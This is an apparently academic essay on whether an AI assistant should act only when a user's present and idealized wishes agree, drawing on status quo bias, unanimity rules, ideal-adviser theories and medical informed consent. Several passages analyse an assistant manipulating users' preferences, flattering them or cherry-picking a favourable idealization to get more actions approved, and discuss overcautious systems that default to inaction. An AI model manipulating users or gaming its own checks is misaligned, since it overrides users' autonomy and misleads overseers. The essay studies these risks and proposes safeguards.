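If an AI had proposed swapping the two groups' services, at least 60% of one group and 58% of the other would have vetoed the change, even if they would have welcomed it on reflection. The agreement rule therefore favours the status quo in two ways, because people's present preferences are biased towards it and the rule keeps it whenever present and idealized preferences conflict. Idealization might remove the bias from the idealized preferences, but not if the AI infers them from people's past choices.

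### The reversal test applied to a pension

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as inappropriately preferring an option because it preserves the status quo, so favouring the default is not a bias if there is a good reason for it. Their reversal test is a way to check for such a reason when someone thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction. If they think changing it in the other direction would also be bad, they need to explain why the present value is better than those on either side, because few values of any quantity are.

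Suppose Alice pays 5% of her salary into a pension. Her assistant suggests 8%, and she objects. She also objects to 2%. Her employer's software filled in the 5%, so it would be a coincidence if that were exactly the right amount. Alice might still have a good reason to keep it. She may have tried other amounts over the years and settled on this one. Changing it may be more trouble than it is worth. Or 5% may be the most she can save and still pay her rent. But if she can only say that she already pays 5%, she has reason to doubt her objections.

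Alice might also appeal to risk, since nobody knows how much money she will need when she is old. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. She could just as easily need more money than she thinks as less.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test goes further. Suppose a new fee takes 3% of Alice's salary out of her 5% pension contribution, so only 2% reaches the pension. Both versions of Alice want the assistant to raise her contribution to 8%, so that 5% still gets through. A year later the fee is dropped, and if nobody does anything, the full 8% will reach the pension. If the assistant shouldn't then cut her contribution back to 5%, there is a strong case that raising it to 8% would have been good even without the fee.

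The agreement rule gives inconsistent results here. Suppose present Alice prefers 5% to 8%, while idealized Alice prefers 8%.

| Situation | Default | Proposed change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is never a fee | Alice saves 5% | Raise her payment to 8% | Present wish vetoes it |
| The fee arrives | Only 2% gets through | Raise her payment to 8%, so that 5% gets through | Both wishes approve |
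| The fee disappears | Alice saves 8% | Cut her payment to 5% | Idealized wish vetoes it |

With the same salary and the same wishes, Alice ends up saving 5% if there was never a fee and 8% if there was one for a year. Bostrom and Ord explain that "status quo" can mean either the present value of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The fee makes these two differ, and the agreement rule protects the second.

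This is a defect if the rule is supposed to find the best pension for Alice. The rule's defenders can reply that they never claimed 5% was best, only that the assistant has no authority to change it while she objects. Bostrom and Ord apply their test only to whether consequences are good and leave open that other moral constraints may apply. The test can show that Alice's objection comes from bias, but it takes a separate argument to show that a biased objection doesn't count. The test is also of little use for the subscription, which either continues or stops, so there is no opposite change to ask about.

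### A hundred people, each with a veto

The default matters far more when an AI acts for a group and every member has a veto. Suppose an AI manages a building with 100 residents, and each approves of a proposed change with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve is

**0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.**

For a 90% chance that everyone approves, each resident would need about a 0.999 probability of approving. If the AI needs both the present and the idealized approval of every resident, and each of these 200 approvals has an independent probability of 0.99, the chance of getting them all falls to 13%. Real residents tend to like and dislike the same things, which raises the chance that everyone approves. But a resident who likes the change may pretend to object until the others offer something in return.

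In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock explain why someone might want unanimity anyway. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* describes many owners drilling into the same underground pool, where each owner's drilling imposes costs on the rest. An owner would gain from collective limits on drilling, but the others might vote for limits that hurt that owner. Each owner can be sure that the group won't impose a loss on them only if every owner must consent.

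But decisions get harder to reach as more people have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock therefore add the losses a voting rule is expected to impose on each person to the time and bargaining it requires. With invented figures, a simple majority might impose losses of 40 and take 10 in time and bargaining, for a total of 50. Requiring 80% agreement might reduce the total to 15 + 20 = 35, while unanimity might bring it to 0 + 100 = 100. On these figures, people who want to keep their own total low would choose the 80% rule and accept that they will sometimes be outvoted.

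The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) explains that Buchanan separated everyday politics from the choice of the rules that govern it. He could therefore still give unanimity a central place, since people might all agree to a constitution that lets majorities decide ordinary questions. Yudkowsky's worry about inertia led him to nearly the reverse for AI. He would require compromise for ordinary rules but not for changing how rules are made.

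In a passage reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, the economist Murray Rothbard complained that Buchanan and Tullock merely assume everyone has agreed to the constitution. He called the unanimity rule "a fallacious support for the status quo". The political scientist Rae argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, and that people can't escape one another's authority.

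Suppose 60 residents of a building want the heating turned up and 40 don't. A unanimity rule requires everyone's consent to change the temperature but no one's to keep it, so the 60 have to live with a temperature they would reject. If the building had been warm to begin with, the 40 would be stuck instead. No temperature has everyone's consent, so the veto protects only the residents who already have the temperature they want.

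This criticism, like the argument about the past's veto over the future, has less force against Alice's veto over her own affairs, because nobody else has to live with the result if her pension stays at 5%.

### Reasons to leave things alone

The best arguments for using inaction as the default appeal to the common view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them, and don't claim that inaction is neutral. Krakovna and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they write that the default may turn out badly, but "the agent does not cause these outcomes". If the assistant cancels Alice's subscription against her will, it takes something away from her, whereas if it lets the subscription run, she wastes her own money.

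Our intuitions may exaggerate the difference between acting and failing to act. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people sometimes prefer a greater harm from an omission to a smaller harm from an action, even when no moral rule seems to be at stake. The difference also matters less once the assistant has taken on a job. If it has paid Alice's bills for a year and stops without telling her, it can't excuse the missed payments by saying that it did nothing.

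Another argument is that waiting often leaves more options open. Suppose selling some shares today has a 60% chance of leaving Alice $1,000 better off and a 40% chance of leaving her $1,000 worse off. Selling today gains her $200 on average. If she could find out which by waiting a week, at a cost of $50, she could sell only if it would help, and would gain 0.6 × $1,000 − $50 = $550 on average. But if the buyer will be gone in a week, waiting just costs her $50. Leaving an infection untreated can also do permanent damage. This argument therefore favors whichever option is easier to undo. For the subscription, that might be letting it lapse if she can rejoin at the same price, or keeping it if she would lose an old discount.

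The danger of mistakes is a stronger reason to default to inaction when a system is very powerful or widely used. A bad financial adviser can ruin a few clients, but a model that advises ten million people can make the same mistake for all of them on the same day. If it wrongly does nothing, they are roughly where they would have been without it, but there may be no limit to the damage if it wrongly acts. Naiff and Goel describe a similar hope behind low-impact AI. Because a catastrophe involves a large change to the world, it may be easier to train a system to avoid large changes than to teach it everything people value.

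Such a system may end up doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that small actions in a chaotic world can have large effects, and that the better a system predicts these effects, the more reason it has to do nothing. The agreement rule partly avoids this because an effect matters only if it conflicts with one of Alice's wishes, and she won't mind if her assistant slightly alters next month's weather.

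Bostrom and Ord's argument about risk also applies here. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could hardly have foreseen music, literature or most of the other benefits. A cautious tribe would have refused and never learned what it had missed. Inaction also limits the damage only if people can still manage without the system, and they become less able to as they hand over more of their affairs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that designers who insist on unambiguous improvements do so "at the risk of privileging inaction".

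Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes between an AI's own caution and its response to an order to stop. Askell and colleagues write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and they consider excessive caution as real a risk as harmfulness. Yet they also want Claude not to undermine properly authorized people who check its behavior, for example by telling it to stop, even if Claude is confident that it is right. These positions are consistent if stopping when told to is rarely harmful. The person who gives the order has decided that inaction is better and can change their mind, whereas an AI that holds back unasked may leave someone without help that nobody else knows they need.

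When Alice turns down the dietitian, the case for inaction is strong because her present refusal is much like an order to stop. The case is weaker when she asks for a burger and only a predicted wish blocks it, because nobody has told the assistant to stop. Even a real order to stop can do harm if it comes at the wrong moment, such as while the assistant is moving Alice's savings between two banks. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what stopping means. A self-driving car could pull over, and the assistant could finish the transfer and then tell Alice which bills are due.

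## Which idealized wishes count, and whether an AI can produce the agreement

Applying the agreement rule requires knowing what Alice wants now and what she would want on reflection. But there may be many well-informed versions of Alice on reflection, each wanting something different. An assistant that gains from acting could change what she wants now, or predict the wishes of whichever version of her agrees with it.

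### Can one mind compare every life?

Connie Rosati has criticized ideal-adviser theories partly for what they demand of the adviser. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, the adviser must know the facts and also understand through imagination how each possible life would go.

One person may not be able to know what each of her possible lives would be like to live. Suppose Alice is choosing between life as a nun and life as a stockbroker. She would have to find silence rewarding to know the convent as a contented nun does, but she might have to find it dull to know the trading floor as a contented broker does. She can't do both at once, and if she tries one life after the other, the first may change how she responds to the second. Amnesia between the two would prevent this, but she would then need to recover both memories and compare them without the same problem coming back.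 Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable".

The objection matters little when the choice is about a burger, because Alice can picture both dinners well enough. It matters much more for decisions that would change who she is, including many of the serious ones where a second check seems most valuable.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self would have any authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Rosati argues that theories appealing to such a self identify a person with her current motivations, so they can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone may have ideals that conflict with what currently moves her. Beaulieu replies by treating those ideals as part of the person's motivation. This helps if Alice already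 knows that she wants to be braver or kinder, but it helps less if she is still deciding which ideals to have.

### Many ideal selves

Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that most people would have many ideal selves even if they were perfectly informed and consistent. Idealization removes some desires, such as the wish to drink bleach, but it also adds others, such as a desire for a fruit the person has never tasted. Once we include everything that people would want if they knew about it, there are far more lives they could reasonably choose.

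Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and cares intensely about the environment. She could become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist, and her own desires would not necessarily rule this out if she would find that life meaningful and enjoy the company of other eco-terrorists.

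Perhaps a single ideal Greenie could understand all these lives, but she might find several equally attractive and have no way to choose. If no single self could understand them all, there are several ideal Greenies who disagree. The terrorist's violence horrifies the conservationist, and the terrorist despises her for contributing so little.

Suppose Greenie asks her AI to accept a job in marine biology. If every ideal self has a veto, either the terrorist or the banker can block it. Adding judges means fewer actions are approved, as it did for Alice's assistant, and here it might leave no career at all. If only one ideal self counts, someone has to justify choosing that one. Leaving out the terrorist is easy to justify because she would kill people, but that reason rests on other people's rights, not on anything Greenie wants. Excluding her also leaves four law-abiding selves who disagree.

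One way to choose among ideal selves is to pick the one most like the actual person. Horne objects that several selves might be equally close, and that it is unclear whether to compare values by their number, strength or duration. More importantly, we idealize people because their present views are often mistaken, so it seems odd to prefer an ideal self for sharing those views. A better reason for an AI's designer to prefer close selves is that people can more easily check predictions about them. Alice, for example, can check tomorrow whether the AI correctly predicted what she would want after a night's sleep. This makes the prediction more trustworthy, but it doesn't give that version of her any more authority.

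Another way is to let the ideal selves vote. Horne suggests that they could rank the options and give each option points for its position, which would probably favour moderate choices over terrorism. But Greenie could never work out the result herself, and she might not care about it, since the ideal selves may have supported the winner for incompatible reasons. An AI could count the votes, but she would have to trust its report of how these hypothetical selves voted.

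### Who chooses the conditions?

We might instead ask Alice which conditions of reflection she trusts. If we use the answer she gives today, a present wish defines the second check, and that wish could be as mistaken as any other. If we use the answer she would give on reflection, we first have to decide which conditions that reflection should meet, which is the question we were trying to answer.

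Requiring that Alice would endorse the conditions after going through them doesn't help much. A cult's training might pass this test, since the people who complete it often think it helped them see the truth.

Even if everyone agreed on full information as the standard, the order in which Alice received it could matter. Suppose she reads a Stoic philosopher and then a chef's memoir. The philosopher might make the chef seem a slave to appetite. If she had read the chef first, the philosopher might have seemed joyless. Both versions of Alice have read the same books, but one wants the burger and the other doesn't. More facts needn't settle this, because the two Alices disagree about how much pleasure matters.

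Treating an idealized wish as an answer that already exists is also too passive. Suppose Alice knows everything relevant and asks herself whether to change careers. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would choose if she knew everything relevant, but she already does and still has to choose. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of "hard choices", in which neither option is better and the person makes one of them worth choosing by deciding on it. If Chang is right, there is no answer until Alice decides, which supports OpenAI's rule against treating a forecast of her decision as the decision itself.

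Idealized wishes are still useful despite these problems. Reasonable idealized versions of Alice may disagree about careers, but nearly all of them would refuse the bleach. A designer could therefore let the idealized wish block an action only when almost every reasonable idealization rejects it, and treat a split among them as indifference. Indifference isn't a veto under the agreement rule, so Alice's present wish would then decide. Someone would still have to say which idealizations are reasonable, but this approach keeps the protection against plain mistakes without requiring the assistant to work out which life is best for her.

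### Letting the actual person choose

Horne proposes letting the actual person choose which ideal self counts. Greenie should do what a particular ideal self would want her to do, namely the one she would choose if she could see them all. That self acts as a trustee, who looks after her interests without having to follow her current preferences. Horne thinks people already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

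One objection is that we idealize people because they are ignorant and weak-willed, so they seem poorly qualified to make the final choice. Horne replies that every candidate remaining at this stage is already fully informed and consistent, so it is up to Greenie which one to follow.

Horne offers this as a theory of what people have reason to do, not as a rule for AI. Nobody could really survey all their ideal selves, but an assistant could describe a few of Alice's to her and ask which one she trusts. Whether the second check would still add anything depends mostly on when she chooses.

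If Alice chooses her ideal self after deciding that she wants the burger, she can pick one that approves of it. In the invented example above, she wanted 6 of the 30 bad actions, and an independent prediction of one idealized wish approved 1.2 of those 6. If she could choose among five independent ideal selves after seeing their verdicts, she would find at least one that approved for about 4 of the 6 actions. The check would still catch mistakes that every ideal self rejects, such as drinking the bleach, but it would miss most of the others.

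If she chooses her adviser in advance, when no particular burger is at stake, the check remains much more useful. The adviser might approve of burgers on Fridays but not of moving her savings into a friend's restaurant, and she couldn't replace it just to get a different answer. She should still be able to change her mind eventually. Horne explains that if she switches, the new ideal self must take account of her earlier commitment and what she would lose by breaking it. An assistant could imitate this by making her wait a week before a new adviser takes over.

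Choosing in advance doesn't protect other people. Horne imagines Greenie seeing the terrorist among her candidates and thinking, "This is what I have been looking for all along." Her present and idealized wishes would then agree, and only a separate rule against harming others could stop the AI from helping her.

It also matters who chooses which possible selves Alice sees. An assistant that shows her five has left out thousands, and it could leave out every one who would object to its plans.

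### What an assistant gains from agreement

Suppose an assistant earns one point for each action it completes and nothing when it holds back. It can think of 100 actions. Alice wants 50 of them, and an honest prediction of her idealized wishes favours 40. If the two are independent, 20 actions meet both conditions. The assistant could look for better actions, or it could talk Alice into wanting 80 of the same 100 and adopt a prediction that favours 90. With the second approach, 72 actions pass and its score more than triples, although the actions are no better than before.

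An AI can learn to produce agreement between a person's present and idealized preferences without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards completed actions, it will reinforce whatever happened to produce that agreement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary chatbot training can already work this way. People compare a model's answers after reading them, so the model may learn to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

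*The self-unalignment problem*, an online post about people whose own motives conflict, gives an example of an AI changing a user's present wishes. A user asks an assistant to help them be more productive. The assistant works out that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the user's attention, so it makes the user stop caring about them. The user becomes more productive, as requested, and may have no complaint afterwards.

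In another of the post's examples, an assistant helps someone choose a holiday with their partner. It simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that they would really like to break up, so it plans to book a horrible hotel that will start a fight. The agreement rule seems to forbid this, because the person doesn't currently want a horrible holiday. But if the assistant describes the hotel as quiet and good value, they may well agree to it. That approval counts only if they knew that the hotel was horrible and that the assistant chose it to start a fight.

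The assistant has even more freedom with the idealized wish, because many idealizations are defensible. If it considers ten, and each has an independent 40% chance of approving an action, at least one will approve more than 99% of the time, and the assistant can report that one as what Alice would want. Sobel defends philosophers against the charge of rigging their theories by arguing that we can know little about what a highly idealized person would want, so someone who wanted a particular answer would be unlikely to choose that standard. But an assistant that gains from acting benefits from this obscurity, because its prediction is hard to prove wrong.

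Training the assistant to care only about immediate results prevents some slow manipulation. Suppose it takes five days to change Alice's tastes, during which the assistant earns nothing, and afterwards it earns 3 points a day instead of 2. Changing her tastes raises the assistant's total only if it counts points more than 15 days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for simple models in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. But short-sighted systems have other reasons to influence people. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that ignores later effects has no reason to avoid it.

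### Teaching and manipulation

An assistant can also produce agreement by teaching. If it shows Alice her blood tests and she decides to see the dietitian, her present wish has moved closer to her idealized one, as a good adviser would hope. A ban on changing people's wishes would prevent this as well as the manipulation.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts, the researcher Nora Ammann warns that AI may cause illegitimate changes in people's values and may also prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, likewise says designers should avoid both.

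For Ammann, whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. It depends mainly on how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Suppose Alice becomes a devoted vegetarian. The change is legitimate if she got curious, took a cookery course and could have quit at any time. It isn't if she joined a group that deprived its members of sleep until they agreed. The case is less clear if an app showed her hundreds of videos about vegetarian food because they kept her watching. Nobody forced her, but she didn't set out to change, and the app may have made it harder for her to stop and think. Ammann treats this account as a starting point.

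*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, turns a similar distinction into criteria for judging conversations. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. The study also doesn't count it as distortion when an AI helps users articulate values they already held, or when users regret an action that simply turned out badly.

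These criteria help an outsider tell whether an assistant taught a user something or took control of their preferences, but the user's own feelings can't settle which happened. In the case where the assistant soothed Alice into eating badly, she might feel that her new outlook represents her perfectly. Ammann's question about control is more useful here, because we can ask whether Alice knew what the assistant was doing and could have stopped it.

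Researchers disagree about value changes that people don't notice. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman and colleagues argue that such a change can alienate people from their own identity, and that designers should take account of this. Aboodi replies that these shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a problem separate from manipulation. Even if Aboodi is right, the shifts matter for the agreement rule. If Alice has gradually absorbed the assistant's views, her approval no longer provides an independent check on its judgment, whether or not anyone manipulated her.

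There is experimental evidence that chatbots can change values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to make one group's moral judgments stricter and another's more lenient, with a third group as a control. The researchers measured how immoral participants thought certain acts were and how much punishment they favoured. The shifts in moral judgment lasted for 14 days. The paper suggests that users may not notice this influence, and cites earlier work in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even when they had been warned about it. The experiment measured moral judgments rather than permission to act, so it doesn't show how easily an assistant could get Alice to approve a particular purchase. But these findings give designers good reason not to rely on a warning label.

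### Safeguards and what they cost

A simple precaution is to record what Alice wants before the assistant makes its case. If she wanted a cautious pension on Monday and a risky one after an hour's conversation, the record will show the change. The moral-values experiment shows that people can take such repeated measurements, at least in research.

However, the record may preserve a mistake. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and then serves them. If the user initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may go on encouraging them after the user has begun to doubt them. In their conspiracy example, a system that first meets Bob when he already believes the theories will keep him believing them, and will draw him back if he recovers. Updating the record from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because Bob will still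 believe the theories and ask for more of the same. It is therefore better for an assistant to use the record to notice changes than to follow it as an instruction. When Alice's wishes change sharply, the assistant can show her the earlier answer and ask what changed her mind, without holding her to it.

Designers could also compare Alice's wishes with those she would have developed without the AI. They can't observe that version of Alice, but they can compare groups. Suppose 60% of people with an assistant would let it manage their savings, compared with 35% of similar people who were randomly denied one. The assistant has raised approval by 25 percentage points. This comparison doesn't show which users changed their minds, or whether the assistant taught them something or wore them down. It also requires withholding the assistant from some people. The moral-values experiment used a control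 group, and Carroll and colleagues cite earlier attempts to estimate how people's preferences would develop without a recommendation system.

Using this baseline as a strict standard has greater drawbacks. One objective that Carroll and colleagues examine judges the AI by the preferences people would have had without it. This lets people develop, but forgoes the AI's help in developing better than they would have alone. It also allows some unwanted influence. Derek, left to himself, would still dream of being a poet, so the AI would push him into a life he hates. A stricter objective requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI, which leaves inaction as the only option in most of the paper's examples. Life without the assistant still includes manipulation, because Alice would see advertisements for burgers anyway.

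Having a separate party make the prediction more directly reduces the assistant's incentive to influence the approvals. In the example with 100 actions, the assistant raised the number that passed from 20 to 72 by influencing both approvals. If somebody else makes the prediction and the predicted approval rate stays at 40%, talking Alice into wanting 80 actions raises the number only to 32, so the assistant still gains from persuasion, but much less. The designer should reward the predictor for matching what Alice says later, after she has had the facts and some time, and never for the number of actions it approves.

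This requires paying for a second system and giving it intimate information about Alice. The two systems may also share mistakes, since models trained on similar text can make the same errors. Buijsman and colleagues point to evidence that language models tend to match American cultural values. Two such models might agree that a reflective person would move away from her parents for a better job, and both be wrong about someone raised elsewhere. The assistant might also learn which descriptions of an action make the predictor more likely to predict agreement, and use them to influence the predictor instead of Alice.

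There is some evidence that models can imitate a particular person. Lang describes a language model that researchers trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers, including some Dennett scholars, couldn't reliably tell its answers from his. But most people don't leave as large and systematic a body of work as Dennett did. The test also checked whether the model sounded like the actual Dennett, and a model could pass while being wrong about what he would have wanted after learning something new.

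The remaining safeguard is to show Alice the prediction and ask whether she recognizes herself in it. Lang proposes an adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and gives advice that narrows the gap. If a host serves meat to a lapsed vegetarian, for example, the adviser might remind the user of their ideals, and the user might reply that they don't hold those ideals.

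Lang sees three possible explanations. The model may have been wrong about the user, the user may have changed, or the user may still hold the ideal and be making excuses. "I have never believed that" suggests the model was wrong, and "I no longer believe that" suggests a real change, but someone making excuses can say either. Lang wants the adviser and the user to reason it through together, each explaining their view. The adviser would ask for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and hard to account for, and it could decline to update its model without one.

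Lang's adviser only gives advice, so the user can ignore it and eat the meat. Under the agreement rule, however, a model that doesn't update can block what the user asks for. Nothing the user says can prove the model wrong if it treats every denial as an excuse, but if it accepts every denial, the user can remove the second check by objecting to it. A reasonable compromise would be to put a time limit on the adviser's doubts. If Alice has heard its reasons and says the same thing a week later, it should accept that it was wrong about her or that she has changed.

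Lang's adviser is a design proposal and Carroll and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, so neither shows how well such safeguards would work with real users. Asking people to recognize a prediction as their own also introduces bias, since they readily recognize themselves in flattering descriptions. It also limits how far the idealization can go. If Alice must recognize the prediction as hers, the assistant can't rely on what she would want after centuries of thought, because she couldn't tell that future self from a stranger. This limit is probably worthwhile for an assistant that orders dinners and manages savings.

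## What informed consent requires

Doctors and medical researchers also have to act on wishes that may rest on mistakes. When a patient is able to decide, they usually explain the choice, allow some time, and go by the patient's answer rather than predict what a wiser version of the patient would want.

### What makes a "yes" valid

The usual analysis divides informed consent into five elements. Suppose a surgeon proposes to remove Alice's gallbladder. The surgeon tells her about the operation and its risks (disclosure), she understands what she hears (comprehension), nobody controls her choice (voluntariness), she is capable of making it (competence), and she agrees (consent).

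Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, think this list describes medical practice better than it defines consent. A surgeon who needed the same operation could give informed consent without being told anything. They define informed consent as an autonomous authorization. Alice gives it if she substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of other people's control, and intentionally authorizes a professional to carry it out.

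If Alice authorizes the operation, she uses her own authority to give the surgeon permission and accepts some responsibility for what follows. A patient who only submits to a doctor's orders, much as a child submits to a head teacher's punishment, hasn't authorized the treatment. By the same standard, a user who clicks "OK" to get rid of a pop-up hasn't authorized anything.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish autonomous authorization from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her twin sister after years of thinking about it. She understands the operation and chooses it freely, but the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one, so the hospital has no legally effective consent. Conversely, some patients satisfy the rules by signing a form they don't understand. Likewise, a log showing that a user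 accepted an assistant's terms doesn't establish that the user understood them.

### One wish improved, or two wishes compared

Informed consent requires information, clear thinking and freedom from pressure, which resemble the conditions that define an idealized wish. But the actual person has to meet them only as far as a real person can, and whoever asked for consent then accepts the answer. Under the agreement rule, the AI must also predict what a further improved version of the person would say.

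Informed consent and the agreement rule give the same result whenever better information removes the conflict between present and idealized preferences, as when Fred looks inside the boxes. They differ when the conflict remains, as when Alice understands her test results and still asks for the burger. She has given valid consent, but the agreement rule may block the order.

Faden and Beauchamp considered adding a further requirement to informed consent but decided against it. White (2017), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, describes it as a condition of authenticity, which requires a choice to fit the person's stable values. Faden and Beauchamp replied that people often make legitimate choices that are out of character, and that many choices, such as what sandwich to have for lunch, have nothing to do with stable values. Authenticity isn't quite the same as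 agreement with an idealized preference, since a person's stable values may be badly informed. But requiring it would have a similar effect, because a free and informed "yes" could be invalid if it didn't express what the person wants more deeply.

White wants to bring authenticity back for high-stakes decisions, mainly to protect patients from their doctors. Doctors tend to question a patient's competence only when the patient rejects their advice, and may take the rejection itself as a sign of misunderstanding. A refusal that fits values the patient has held for years is evidence against this suspicion. White therefore uses a person's deeper values to defend their present wish, while the agreement rule uses the idealized wish to block it.

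Consent requirements can also become stricter without involving idealized preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the standard tends to rise with the risk and impact of what the doctor proposes. A nurse may draw blood from a patient who silently holds out an arm, but a surgeon needs much more than that. Alice's assistant could likewise order a burger when she asks for one, but check that she can explain the terms before it sells her house. This is a serious alternative to requiring agreement between her present and idealized preferences only for grave actions, because it sets a higher standard for her actual consent when the stakes are high and doesn't require predicting her idealized preference.

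### A "no" needs less than a "yes"

Under informed consent, a patient's refusal overrides the judgment of any number of experts. If a competent adult refuses a substantial intervention and nobody else is in serious danger, doctors are not allowed to go ahead, even if the intervention would help and the patient had agreed to it several times before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a future in which highly reliable algorithms predict that patients will be glad of treatments they are refusing. Under present rules, doctors would still have to respect those refusals.

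A foolish refusal also counts. *Mental Capacity Act* (2026), from the Health Research Authority (HRA), explains that in England and Wales everyone must presume that an adult has capacity, and that an unwise decision isn't enough to show otherwise. People lack capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate their decision. An assistant that used this test couldn't conclude from Alice's eating habits that she lacks the capacity to choose her dinner.

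Consent usually requires understanding, but a refusal usually stands even when it is misinformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation that would prevent a moderate disability because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. Even though there is no time to correct him, current practice forbids restraining him to operate. If he had agreed to an operation because of an equally serious misunderstanding, most theories of consent would not count his consent as valid.

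One explanation for this asymmetry is that medicine acts on the body. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin remarked that he could move out of a house his architect had got wrong, but "I cannot move from my body." If this were the whole explanation, Alice's refusal of an appointment would have much less force, because making a booking doesn't affect her body. But people also defend consent because it preserves trust and prevents one person from having arbitrary control over another. These reasons also apply to an assistant that holds her passwords and manages her savings. Her refusal therefore seems to matter here as it would in a clinic, though less when the matter is trivial.

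A "yes" is less binding than a refusal, because it permits a doctor to act without obliging the doctor to do so. Patients on a waiting list can't claim the next available organ by freely demanding it. So an assistant that declines to order Alice's burger hasn't violated the consent requirement, but it needs some other reason for declining. A hospital can point to the patients ahead in the queue, while an assistant following the agreement rule can only tell Alice that she wouldn't want the burger on reflection, even though she has just reflected and asked for it. Medical consent therefore supports letting a person's present refusal veto an action, but gives little support to letting a competent adult's predicted refusal do the same.

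Alice might prefer not to decide everything herself. Faden and Beauchamp think a patient can autonomously authorize a doctor to make all the decisions about treatment. Bioethicists usually disapprove of such blanket permission, but it is easier to accept when the patient can take back control at any time. A user who tells an assistant to "handle my bills as you think best" is in a similar position if the assistant stops when told to.

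### Research that needs two approvals

Some medical rules require two approvals, mostly for people who can't give valid consent alone. In US research covered by the Department of Health and Human Services' *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020), researchers normally need a parent's permission and the child's agreement, or assent, if the child is capable of giving it. An ethics committee judges whether the child is capable, based on age, maturity and psychological state. When a study poses more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit, researchers usually need both parents' permission as well as the child's assent.

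Requiring both a child's assent and a parent's permission is only loosely similar to the agreement rule. A child's assent expresses a present wish, but a parent who gives permission makes a judgment about the child and needn't predict what the child would want on reflection.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, comes much closer to requiring agreement between present and idealized preferences. Suppose researchers want a man with advanced dementia to wear a sleep monitor, but he can't understand the study well enough to consent. They must ask someone who cares for him or takes an interest in his welfare, such as his daughter, whether he should take part and what he would probably want if he had capacity. If she advises that he would probably decline, they may not include him. They also may not do anything to which he appears to object. If he keeps pulling the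 monitor off, they have to stop, even if his daughter is sure that he would once have been glad to help.

Either a present objection or a predicted one can therefore block the research. Unlike the agreement rule, though, these rules don't require the man to want the monitor, only not to resist it. His daughter imagines him with his capacity restored, which is a much smaller idealization than full information and long reflection. The rules cover only research that an approved ethics committee has accepted, and HRA notes that they exclude trials of medicines, which have separate regulations.

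Both countries let researchers go ahead without one of the approvals in certain cases.

| What is missing | When researchers may continue | What holding back could cost the person |
|---|---|---|
| A capable child's assent | The study offers a benefit important to the child's health or well-being that is available only through research | The benefit |
| An adult's cooperation | The step is meant to protect the adult from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort | Harm, pain or discomfort |
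| Advice from a carer | Treatment is urgent, the research step can't wait, and an independent doctor agrees or, failing that, researchers follow a procedure approved beforehand | A delay in urgent treatment |
| Support for staying in the study | Stopping a treatment would put the adult's health at significant risk | Damage to health |

In each case, the law relaxes a requirement because inaction could harm the person the requirement protects. The agreement rule has no such exception, so it applies in the same way whether the person would miss a treatment or a questionnaire.

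A designer could borrow this idea, but not to justify overriding Alice. The children and adults in these studies either can't decide for themselves or have limited legal authority to do so, whereas a competent adult may refuse the same treatment and bear the consequences. For Alice, the exceptions suggest that her predicted objection shouldn't always block what she asks for. If she asks her assistant to pay overdue rent and it predicts that she would object on reflection, the risk of eviction is a good reason to pay anyway, though it would be no reason to pay if she had told the assistant not to.

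### When there is no time to ask

An unconscious woman arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Nobody knows her wishes or can reach her family. Doctors treat her without consent, and they often justify this by saying that they presume it. This more plausibly means that she would consent if she could. It can't mean that she probably has consented, because she hasn't.

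Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two objections to relying on what someone would have agreed to. The simpler one is that consent is a power and has no effect until somebody uses it, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal.

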